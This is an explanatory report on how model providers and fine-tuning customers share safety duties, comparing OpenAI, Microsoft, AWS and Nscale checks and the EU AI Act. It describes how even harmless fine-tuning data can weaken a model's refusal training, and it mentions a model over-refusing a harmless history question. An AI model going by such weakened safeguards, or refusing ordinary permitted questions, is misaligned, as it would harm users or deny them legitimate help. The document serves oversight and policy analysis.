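# Dividing safety duties between model providers and customers who fine-tune them

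## How fine-tuning services work and how cloud companies divide security duties

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset, so that the model does a particular job better or answers in a particular style. Microsoft, Amazon and other companies sell it as a hosted service. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer builds a product on the result. The original model already has safeguards, the main one being its training to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken that safeguard even when the customer's data are harmless. Two or more companies have shaped the finished model, and none of them has a full view of it. This raises the question of which protections the provider should switch on by default and which duties the customer should carry. Cloud companies faced a similar question about computer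 security years ago, and they now also apply their answer, the shared responsibility model, to AI.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on huge amounts of general text. This training does not specifically teach the model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers teach refusal in a later round of training by showing the model harmful queries paired with refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). The model learns to imitate these pairs as it would any other training examples.

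The name for this kind of training by example is supervised fine-tuning. Its objective, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation, is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\ y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here the dataset D holds *N* examples, and θ stands for the weights. In example *i*, *xᵢ* is the prompt and *yᵢ* is the desired response, which is *nᵢ* tokens long. The term *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the desired response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training goes through each desired response token by token, adds up how improbable each token was under the model, and adjusts the weights to lower the average total across the dataset. In safety training, D mixes ordinary questions and answers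 with toxic prompts and refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training set and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Xue and colleagues found that models also learn to associate refusal with harmless cues in the training prompts, and so turn away innocent questions. For example, a model might refuse a history pupil who asks how gunpowder changed siege warfare, so a customer can have a legitimate reason to want a model that refuses less. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method changes how a model computes a refusal. No method spread refusal beyond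 a few fragile components, preserved general ability and allowed correction by small edits all at the same time. Customers therefore start from safeguards that differ from model to model and already have weak points.

### What fine-tuning changes

A customer's supervised fine-tuning job uses the same formula, except that the dataset D is now the customer's file. If that file contains no refusals, nothing in the objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse, and nothing protects the weights that refusals depend on. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual commercial sequence, in which the provider aligns the model once, hosts it, and then runs a lighter second pass on each customer's data. The provider does not repeat the expensive RLHF step, so it assumes, as the paper points out, that the refusals will survive whatever the customer uploads.

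The second pass is light because most services avoid retraining every weight. They commonly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with *k* rows and *d* columns, the tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has *k* rows and only *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is far smaller than *k* or *d*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* set to 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, according to *LoRA* (2021). Training usually starts with B at zero, so that the model at first behaves exactly as before, and the service can merge the finished addition into the original weights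 at no extra running cost, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains.

Freezing the original weights does not protect the refusal training, because the model's answers depend on the sum W₀ + BA, and a small BA can work against the effect of W₀.

### One job from upload to retirement

Suppose a company builds an AI tutor for schools by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products. OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft is the provider because it runs the platform, the tutor company is the customer, and the pupils are its end users. Microsoft's *Announcing fine-tuning for customization and support for new models in Azure AI* describes a similar case, in which Khan Academy fine-tuned Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to find and fix students' mathematics mistakes.

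The company begins by collecting dialogues in which good teachers help children with fractions or photosynthesis. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones, and recommends hundreds or thousands for a serious job. When the company uploads the file, the platform checks its format, text encoding and size. The company knows where each dialogue came from and what the pupils will be like. Microsoft holds the file but knows little of this. Microsoft states that training data, prompts and answers are not available to the developers of the models in this part of its catalogue, so OpenAI cannot see the file.

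Next, the service screens the training data. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft described an automatic scan that stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, tells the customer which categories caused the failure, and charges nothing. Because such a scan looks for harmful material, it might flag lessons on genocide but would pass a file of cheerful algebra examples with no refusals.

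The company then sets how many times training will run through the data and how strongly each step will change the weights, or leaves both at their defaults. Microsoft runs the job on its own machines, which takes minutes to hours. A sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, on a tiny dataset, took about fifteen minutes. While a job runs, the company can watch the loss (from the formula above) and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Both numbers measure how closely the model reproduces the teachers' dialogues, so a model that had stopped refusing altogether could still score well on them. After each pass through the data, the service saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the model, and the company can deploy any of the last three.

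Microsoft and the customer both test the tuned model, but for different things. Microsoft checks it for harmful responses before deployment, and its service logs only whether the model is deployable, so the customer has no record of how narrowly a model passed. The customer's own tests mostly measure how well the tutor teaches. OpenAI advises customers to set up such tests before fine-tuning and to hold back part of their dataset for them. That is sensible advice for checking quality, but testing the tutor on held-back algebra lessons will not show how it answers a pupil who asks about self-harm.

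The customer decides whether to deploy the model. Microsoft's standard roles let ordinary users train a model but allow only owners to deploy it, which gives the customer a natural point for a second person to review the test results. If the customer turns on automatic deployment, the model is deployed without a pause for that review. The customer also writes the system message (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), sets the content filter's thresholds, and decides which pupils may use the tutor and for what.

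Once the tutor is live, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time. Separately, it looks for patterns that suggest abuse of the service. Flagged samples go to automated review and, where necessary, to authorised Microsoft employees, although some customers can get approval to have the human review turned off. The tutoring company can read its pupils' conversations only if it keeps them, and they are not always saved by default. Bedrock, the rival platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does not log prompts and answers until the customer enables logging, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

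Suppose the tutor gives a thirteen-year-old advice on extreme dieting. A teacher will probably tell the company. Microsoft may never notice, because its abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour, and this was a single bad answer from a well-meaning customer. The company can take the tutor offline, return to an earlier checkpoint or tighten the filter. Microsoft can restrict or suspend the account if it detects severe or repeated abuse. AWS has similar powers over Bedrock customers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who fails to reply, so an unread email could take a school tutor offline.

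Either the provider or the customer can retire a fine-tuned model. Microsoft deletes a deployment that has sat idle for more than 15 days but keeps the underlying model, which the customer can redeploy or delete. Retirement of the base model is more disruptive. On OpenAI's own platform, a tuned model lasts only as long as its base, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1-nano. The customer must then tune a newer model and repeat the safety tests, since the old results apply only to the retired model. OpenAI is also withdrawing from self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning still included several of OpenAI's in May 2026, so customers who want to tune an OpenAI model may increasingly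 have to use a platform run by another company.

### Who holds the weights

The tutor company could avoid hosted services by downloading a model with open weights and training it on its own computers. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, it would then choose where the model runs and be responsible for how the model handles data. It would lose Microsoft's data scan, release check, filter and abuse monitoring unless it built substitutes. The model's developer can go to court to enforce any licence it attached, but has no technical means of monitoring, filtering or recalling a copy on someone else's machine. Any safeguards from the developer must therefore already be in the weights, and the customer can remove them through further training.

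Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's service. Customers who fine-tune a catalogue model for Microsoft's pay-per-use hosting have exclusive use of the result and can delete it, but they cannot download it. Default protections are therefore practical for hosted fine-tuning but not for downloaded weights. Microsoft also offers a middle option, in which it places a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages, and the customer does much more of the work of running the model.

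The model's developer and the platform that hosts it are sometimes the same company. Amazon fills both roles for a customer who fine-tunes Nova 2 Lite, one of the models covered in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. When the two are separate companies, the developer knows how it trained the model to refuse requests but may not see how customers use it. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs other developers' models in accounts that those developers cannot access.

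A developer can still set conditions on models that another company hosts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are available on Bedrock only to customers who agree that AWS may keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* describes this review as the developer's condition of access, though AWS carries it out and shares no content with the developer. The rule covers use of the models in general, but fine-tuning could work the same way, with the developer setting a requirement and the platform enforcing it. On Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic itself hosts and runs the Claude models that customers buy, according to an answer on the Microsoft help forum. The tutor company might therefore use two models through the same website and have a different company responsible for the safeguards on each.

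### Security of the cloud and security in the cloud

A shared responsibility model is a cloud provider's published statement of which security duties are its own and which are the customer's. The best-known wording is in AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud (the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services) and customers responsible for security "in" the cloud (what they put there and how they set it up).

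The division of security duties depends on the kind of service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes three kinds, which Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) adopts: infrastructure as a service (rented machines), platform as a service (a managed environment on which customers build) and software as a service (a finished program). The customer's share shrinks at each step, as Microsoft's *What does shared responsibility in the cloud mean* (2016) explains. If the tutor company rents a bare server from AWS, it must patch the operating system and configure the firewall. If it keeps pupils' records in Amazon's managed storage service, S3, AWS maintains the operating system, while the company makes the encryption choices and decides who may open the files. If it buys a finished gradebook program, it has even less to do, but Microsoft lists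 data, devices, accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility under every arrangement.

Cloud companies assign each security duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. This is reasonable, but it leaves customers responsible for many settings, which they often get wrong.

Both companies have extended this scheme to AI. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* repeats the "of" and "in" formula almost unchanged, and elsewhere AWS makes customers responsible for everything they and their end users put into the service and everything that comes out. Microsoft's AI guidance divides the work into three layers: the AI platform, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. Security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished AI products, and to build custom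 models only if they have deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI. These documents show which duties the companies accept and which they decline, but they are not evidence that the duties are divided correctly.

### Where the comparison with the cloud breaks down

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas configuring a cloud service leaves the underlying product the same. If the tutor company leaves its S3 storage open to the public, S3 still works as AWS built and tested it, and correcting the setting fixes the problem. The developer's safety tests, however, describe the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, there is no setting that anyone can find and reverse to restore them.

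Microsoft's guidance places the model's weights in the platform layer, where someone must build and safeguard them. Fine-tuning makes it difficult to assign this work according to who performs it, because the customer supplies the data that change the model's behaviour, while the provider's machines carry out the changes to the weights.

Like the tutor company, customers on rented servers alter the product, and AWS holds them responsible for what they install on the operating system. But those customers can read the system's files, patch them and reinstall a clean copy without the fault. The tutor company can only test its model by asking it questions and judging the answers, and going back to the untuned model means losing the tutoring skill it paid for. The provider has better tools for such tests and sees many more tuned models, but it does not know what a twelve-year-old student is likely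 to type.

The comparison with cloud security fits the filters around a model better than it fits the model's weights. A filter on prompts and answers is a separate component with thresholds that someone sets, and training the model does not change it. Cloud companies already know how to assign responsibility for settings like these, but they have much less precedent for assigning responsibility for the weights after a customer fine-tunes the model.

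## What fine-tuning providers check and what they leave to customers

OpenAI and Microsoft both accept some responsibility for a model's weights after a customer has fine-tuned it. Each tests the fine-tuned model for harmful answers and refuses to deploy it if it fails, and customers cannot turn the test off. AWS and Nscale, a British cloud company that rents out computing power for AI, do not mention such a test where they list the duties that come with fine-tuning. All four leave it to customers to find out whether the model suits their purpose.

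### Screening the training data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* originally promised two checks, a scan of uploaded training files and a test of the finished model, for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. By April 2026, Microsoft had dropped the list of models from its transparency note on OpenAI's models. In the note, Microsoft treats the risks of fine-tuning as common to every OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune on the platform. It also writes that it has added evaluation steps for "advanced fine-tuned models", but does not define the phrase. This most likely means that the tutor company's GPT-4.1-mini gets both checks.

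It is less clear whether the checks apply to open-weight models. Microsoft also lets Foundry customers fine-tune Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, but the transparency note covers only models from OpenAI. Microsoft's privacy documentation describes safety evaluations for a wider group called Azure Direct Models, but does not list the models in it. A company that chose Qwen for its tutor would have to ask Microsoft whether the checks apply.

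OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning describes only a test of the finished model, but OpenAI also screens training files, as shown by a rejection notice that a developer copied into the 2025 forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*. The notice gave two possible reasons: the file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it was an attempt to produce a model whose outputs would violate them. The second reason can apply even if no single line breaks a rule. For example, a thousand examples might each be innocuous but together teach a model to go along with whatever a user asks.

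AWS approaches training data as a cloud company traditionally would. Its *Model customization access and security* explains how a customer creates the role that lets Bedrock read training files from S3, how it can encrypt the files and the finished model with its own key, and how to keep the whole job on a private network, which AWS recommends. Bedrock's web console can create the role automatically unless the job uses a private network, in which case the customer must write it by hand. These settings all protect the files from outsiders, but none of them concerns what the files would teach the model.

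Nscale is unusual in publishing a table of duties with a column for fine-tuning. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for the content and quality of training data, access control, the settings of the training job, and legal compliance. Nscale says it has "no visibility into the substance of these decisions" and so cannot take responsibility for them. But the same table makes Nscale responsible for storing the dataset and running the training, which requires its machines to read the data. Nscale could therefore scan the files automatically, as Microsoft does. Its lack of visibility is better understood as a choice, which customers with confidential data may well prefer.

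### Testing the finished model

After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. Two cover hate speech, with and without threats. Seven others cover threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, expressions of intent to self-harm, and advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting. OpenAI defines the remaining four (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) largely by its own policies. For example, "advice" means advice that breaks them.

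OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and sends the customer a message naming the category. The customer can also retrieve the results through the API. OpenAI suggests adding training data aimed at the failed category and training again. It refers customers to its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for how its models should behave, for guidance on what to add.

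Microsoft tests a tuned model by simulating a conversation with it and rating the answers, as it does with untuned language models. When it introduced the test, Microsoft named four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. These overlap heavily with OpenAI's list but leave out illicit advice. If both companies tuned a model on the same file and it gave pupils good instructions for shoplifting or credit-card fraud, it could fail on OpenAI's platform but pass a test limited to Microsoft's four categories. Extreme dieting, the subject of the tutor's bad answer in the earlier example, falls under self-harm on both lists, so both companies might test for it, though probably not with questions worded the way a thirteen-year-old would ask them.

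The thresholds in Microsoft's evaluation "cannot be modified by customers", and they stay the same even if a customer changes its live content filter. A hospital might loosen the live filter so that doctors can discuss injuries, but its tuned model would still have to meet the standard threshold for violence. If a customer pauses training, Microsoft still runs the safety evaluation before the customer can deploy the resulting checkpoint.

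OpenAI gives the customer results by category. Microsoft runs its evaluation in a private workspace for each customer and logs only the verdict. This protects the customer's confidentiality, but Microsoft cannot tell from the service's log which kinds of fine-tuning tend to bring a model close to failing.

Nscale's table assigns the base model's weights to Nscale and the training data to the customer, but it does not list the tuned weights produced from them or any testing of the tuned model. AWS's instructions for securing a customisation job cover files, keys and network connections, and they don't mention testing the model's answers either. Neither company says it skips such tests, but a customer who read these documents to learn its duties would not learn that anyone needs to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

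Companies can also train a model in one place and deploy it in another. Microsoft advertises that customers can deploy models they have trained themselves through Foundry, using Fireworks AI, a company that specialises in running open-weight models quickly. Microsoft recommends Foundry's built-in safety evaluators to customers who still need to measure the risks. This evaluation is optional, whereas Foundry requires one before a customer can deploy a GPT-4.1-mini tuned there.

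### Filters, logs and monitoring after release

A live filter can catch some harmful answers from a model that should have failed its release check. Microsoft applies default safety settings to all models in Foundry except audio models such as Whisper. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of Microsoft's portal, lists medium severity as the default text threshold for pay-per-use catalogue models. At that level, the filter blocks text that glorifies violence or insults a particular group, but allows milder material, such as prejudiced opinions without threats.

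Customers can turn this filter off for an individual deployment, either at the start or later. They can also lose it by accident if they call the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, because the filter is then inactive unless they build it in themselves. Microsoft warns that working without the filter raises the risk of exposing users to harmful content. Because the filter depends on the interface, it gives much weaker protection than the release check, which applies however the customer connects to the model.

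Bedrock customers start with fewer safeguards. AWS sells a filter called Guardrails, but customers have to configure it and attach it to the model, and logging is off until they enable it. OpenAI offers a separate moderation model that developers can use to check text. One of its interfaces also stores a model's responses for 30 days by default, so customers have at least a short record to examine after a complaint.

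AWS keeps some traffic for safety purposes, and the rules depend on the model. For all OpenAI models except four open-weight ones, AWS holds prompts and answers for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags them, though eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic, and its staff may review whatever the classifier flags. The Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program exempts eligible customers from this retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic too, and it plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

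These records are for detecting abuse and do not replace the customer's own logs. A company that used Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock and never enabled logging would have no copy of its users' conversations, while AWS would keep up to 30 days of them. If a parent complained about an answer, the company would be less able to investigate than AWS.

### What customers have to do

OpenAI tells customers to conduct their "own evaluations of the fine-tuned model" and make sure it suits their use. In June 2026, it announced that it would close Evals, its own product for such testing, on 30 November, and directed users to Promptfoo. Customers who had built safety tests in Evals had to move them elsewhere to keep them.

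Microsoft gives customers a longer list. They should choose training data that are relevant, diverse and balanced, and remove personal information. They should also test the tuned model on a wide range of inputs, audit its answers once it is in use, and give end users clear and accurate information about it. Microsoft's code of conduct applies to both tuned and original models.

Microsoft explains these duties by describing four main risks of fine-tuning. The model may pick up stereotypes or errors from poor data, lose general knowledge if the data are too narrow, repeat passages of its training data word for word, or become harder to explain. Microsoft does not present the list as complete, but it omits the central problem, which is that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The note attributes harmful output to harmful or low-quality data, so a customer who carefully cleaned its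 data as advised could reasonably believe that it had dealt with the danger.

AWS makes customers responsible for "data input into, and content generated using, Amazon Bedrock." This rule is much shorter and broader, and it has no exception for harmful answers caused by a fault in the original model, which the customer did not build and cannot inspect. Nscale similarly makes customers responsible for legal and regulatory compliance, but it shares the work of responding to incidents.

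### The services compared

The table below compares four services' safety measures at each stage of a fine-tuned model's life. "Mandatory" means the customer cannot turn the measure off, and "optional" means the customer has to turn it on. "Not stated" means the documents discussed above describe no such measure, though the company may still have one. The Microsoft row applies to OpenAI's models on Foundry.

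| Service | Screening of training data | Release check | Live filter | Provider's abuse monitoring | Customer's record of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mandatory | Mandatory, 13 categories | Optional | Not stated | On by default in one interface, for 30 days |
| Microsoft | Mandatory | Mandatory, fixed thresholds | On by default | On by default; some customers can end human review | Depends on the features used |
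| AWS | Not stated | Not stated | Optional | Automatic checks at AWS's discretion; retention mandatory for some models | Optional |
| Nscale | Not stated; content is the customer's duty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Customer's duty |

Google's tuning service and two services for open-weight models, Together and Tinker, are outside the comparison, so the table implies nothing about their checks.

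The difference between the first two rows and the last two partly reflects what the companies sell. OpenAI develops the models it tunes, and Microsoft has a close commercial relationship with OpenAI, so both risk their reputations if a tuned GPT model behaves badly. Nscale's customers could download many of the same open-weight models and train them elsewhere without any checks. A mandatory test might therefore cost Nscale some business without preventing much harm by determined customers. It could still help a well-meaning customer who didn't know its model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

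### Complaints about rejected data

Some developers complain on support forums that these checks reject harmless data without a usable explanation. These complaints are anecdotal, the datasets are private, and developers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post.

The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could not train GPT-4.1-mini or several related models on a file that had worked on the older GPT-3.5. The developer had run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation model with the threshold set to 0.001, low enough to catch faint signs of harmful content, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI's notice did not identify the examples or policy behind the block. OpenAI's community forum listed other threads with similar titles between August and October 2025, including one from a developer whose file had also passed the public moderation check. None of these threads had more than one reply.

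OpenAI can reject a file that the public tool clears, so customers cannot use the tool to predict whether a file will pass, and they may spend weeks preparing a dataset before they find out. A clean result does not prove that OpenAI was wrong, because the tool checks separate pieces of text and OpenAI may have objected to the file as a whole.

The best evidence of an actual fault comes from another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. In it, a customer trained GPT-4.1-mini to turn questions about data analysis into step-by-step plans, and the model failed OpenAI's release check. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data, settings and random seed, and this time it failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop the problem from recurring, and advised waiting a day or two before trying again. The failed repeat and the update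 suggest that the check had changed.

Chance could also produce a reversal like this if a model is close to the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a category has 100 test prompts and that OpenAI blocks a model that gives more than five harmful answers. If the model has a 5% chance of fulfilling each harmful request, independently of the others, it will pass about 62% of the time. The customer could therefore see the same model approved one day and blocked the next. A provider could make such results less puzzling by telling the customer how close the model came to the threshold.

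Other failures have nothing to do with safety. In March 2026, a thread on OpenAI's community forum reported jobs that stopped with an internal error after three attempts at a moderation test labelled "refusals_v3". The label suggests that OpenAI tests refusals directly, but it does not show what counts as a pass.

Microsoft's customers have a similar grievance. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to change its live content filters. It wanted to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and needed violent examples in the training data. Microsoft's scan rejected the file for violence despite that approval, and Ayala asked whether Microsoft could also adjust the data check. Without the violent examples, the classifier would not have served its purpose, which may well have been to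 make another service safer.

Microsoft's notice to Ayala at least named the type of harm and had a field for the line numbers of sample passages. These details matter because both companies expect the customer to correct its data after a failure. A customer that doesn't know which examples caused the failure has to guess which lines to delete, and it may remove useful examples or arrive at a version that passes only by chance.

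### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which has the most detailed published list of release checks in the table. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It stops accepting any new jobs on 6 January 2027.

OpenAI said it was winding down fine-tuning because customers no longer need it as much. Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers, quoted an email in which OpenAI told customers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" than earlier ones. A customer who once needed hundreds of examples to get a particular format can now often just ask for it. The passage Tessl quotes does not mention safety. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company making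 the decision. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and a developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power, but neither offered evidence.

Existing fine-tuned models last only as long as their base models, which may not be long for many customers. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-nano all had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini will leave OpenAI's API on 14 January 2027. A customer who started a final fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1-mini in early January would then have little more than a week to use the resulting model.

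That date is uncertain because it comes from a small technology site. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless there are safety or legal concerns. As of August 2026, its retirement list did not yet include GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, so a mid-January shutdown would give customers less notice than the policy promises. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) repeated in early December that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in January. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

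OpenAI recommends only untuned models as replacements for its retired tuned models. For example, it suggests GPT-5.5 in place of a tuned GPT-4 and GPT-5.4-nano in place of a tuned GPT-4.1-nano. A customer who switches to one of these replacements loses the effects of its earlier tuning, including any weakening of refusals.

Microsoft has been trying to win the customers that OpenAI is turning away. In February 2026, it announced that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and it invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and existing code. It set 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for deployed versions of a tuned GPT-4o, about eleven weeks after the date Digital Matters gives for OpenAI's platform. Customers who move to Microsoft will still face a mandatory release check, but those who move to an open-weight model on a service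 such as Nscale may have to arrange their own check and may not know they need one.

### Thresholds and error rates

A mandatory check protects the public only if it catches unsafe models, and the companies' documents don't show how often it does. OpenAI and Microsoft describe thresholds without giving their values, and they don't state how many tuned models they have blocked, how many unsafe ones have passed, or how often they have rejected a harmless one. Under the hypothetical rule above, which allows five failures in 100 prompts, a model that fulfilled 3% of harmful requests would pass about 92% of the time. The real rules may be much stricter or much looser. Measuring how well such checks work requires testing them on models with known faults.

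## What the law assigns to the provider and to the customer

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make AI models and on companies that build products with them. It requires almost no customers to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. The European Commission decides who counts as the maker of a modified model mainly by how much computing the modification used, and fine-tuning uses very little. A customer can still have heavy duties if it uses a model for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as marking pupils' work. People harmed by a tuned model may also be able to sue the customer, the provider or both.

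### What the AI Act asks of model providers

In the Act, the "provider" of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4.1-mini, even if the tutor company fine-tunes the model on Microsoft's platform.

The strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵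 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. Its provider must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and may well retire before then.

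None of these duties requires OpenAI to show that its model still refuses harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it. The testing duty comes closest, but it concerns systemic risks, and a tutor giving one pupil dangerous dieting advice is not a systemic risk.

### The one-third threshold

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) call such a company a downstream modifier and treat it as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

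For some dense large language models (those that use all their weights on every token), the Commission accepts this estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, with repeated passes counted each time. If a developer trained a dense 70-billion-parameter model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, a large file by the standards of these services, uses about 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP. The customer would need about 2.4 million times as much compute to become a provider. The formula somewhat overstates the compute used in LoRA tuning, because LoRA skips the calculation of updates for the frozen weights.

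*P* is the same for the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out of the comparison. A customer therefore exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For the guidelines' example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, that is more than 1.1 trillion tokens.

Many customers cannot do this calculation because developers such as OpenAI do not publish their models' size or training compute. Under the Commission's fallback, customers who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure use a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The table applies each rule to the same fine-tuning job.

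| Original model | Threshold (FLOP) | How many times too small the job is | Tokens needed to cross the line with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known compute of 3×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 2.4 million | 24 trillion |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | 790,000 | 7.9 trillion |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3×10²² | 7,900 | 79 billion |

Even under the most demanding fallback, almost no customer of a fine-tuning service becomes a provider. The Commission intended this. It describes the test as mainly forward-looking and concedes that few modifications may currently meet it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines do not settle whether smaller modifications count cumulatively, and advises companies to keep a running total. Cumulative counting could matter to a company that retrains models on a huge scale,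 but the customer in the example would have to repeat its job 2.4 million times to meet the test.

Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, which is what the Commission's documentation and copyright rules address, but it is a poor proxy for safety. A short fine-tuning job on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without teaching it much.

Under the guidelines, one could argue that even a small fine-tuning job can make a customer a provider. The threshold of one-third of the original compute is only "indicative", and the underlying test includes whether the change significantly affects systemic risk. A customer who used a few million tokens to remove the refusals from a very capable model might meet that test. In its FAQ, the Commission is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document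 binds the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission has promised to review its guidelines on general-purpose AI as technology and the market change. The Commission's own page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. A July newsletter from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint rather than a sign of a new version.

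### Who answers for smaller changes

The guidelines do not settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers from this that the original provider remains responsible unless the customer markets the modified model under its own name. That exception could be very large if it covered every product with a customer's brand on it, but it probably would not cover the tutor company, which sells a tutoring program and not a model.

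Orrick also identifies a practical problem with its own reading, which is that the original provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but the Act does not oblige a modifier to tell it anything. On Foundry, OpenAI cannot see the tutor company's training file. Orrick proposes that providers use contracts to require modifiers to share information about their changes. This could create a problem for providers of open-weight models, who may lose the Act's open-source exemptions if they restrict modification too heavily, although the Commission allows proportionate terms aimed at safety.

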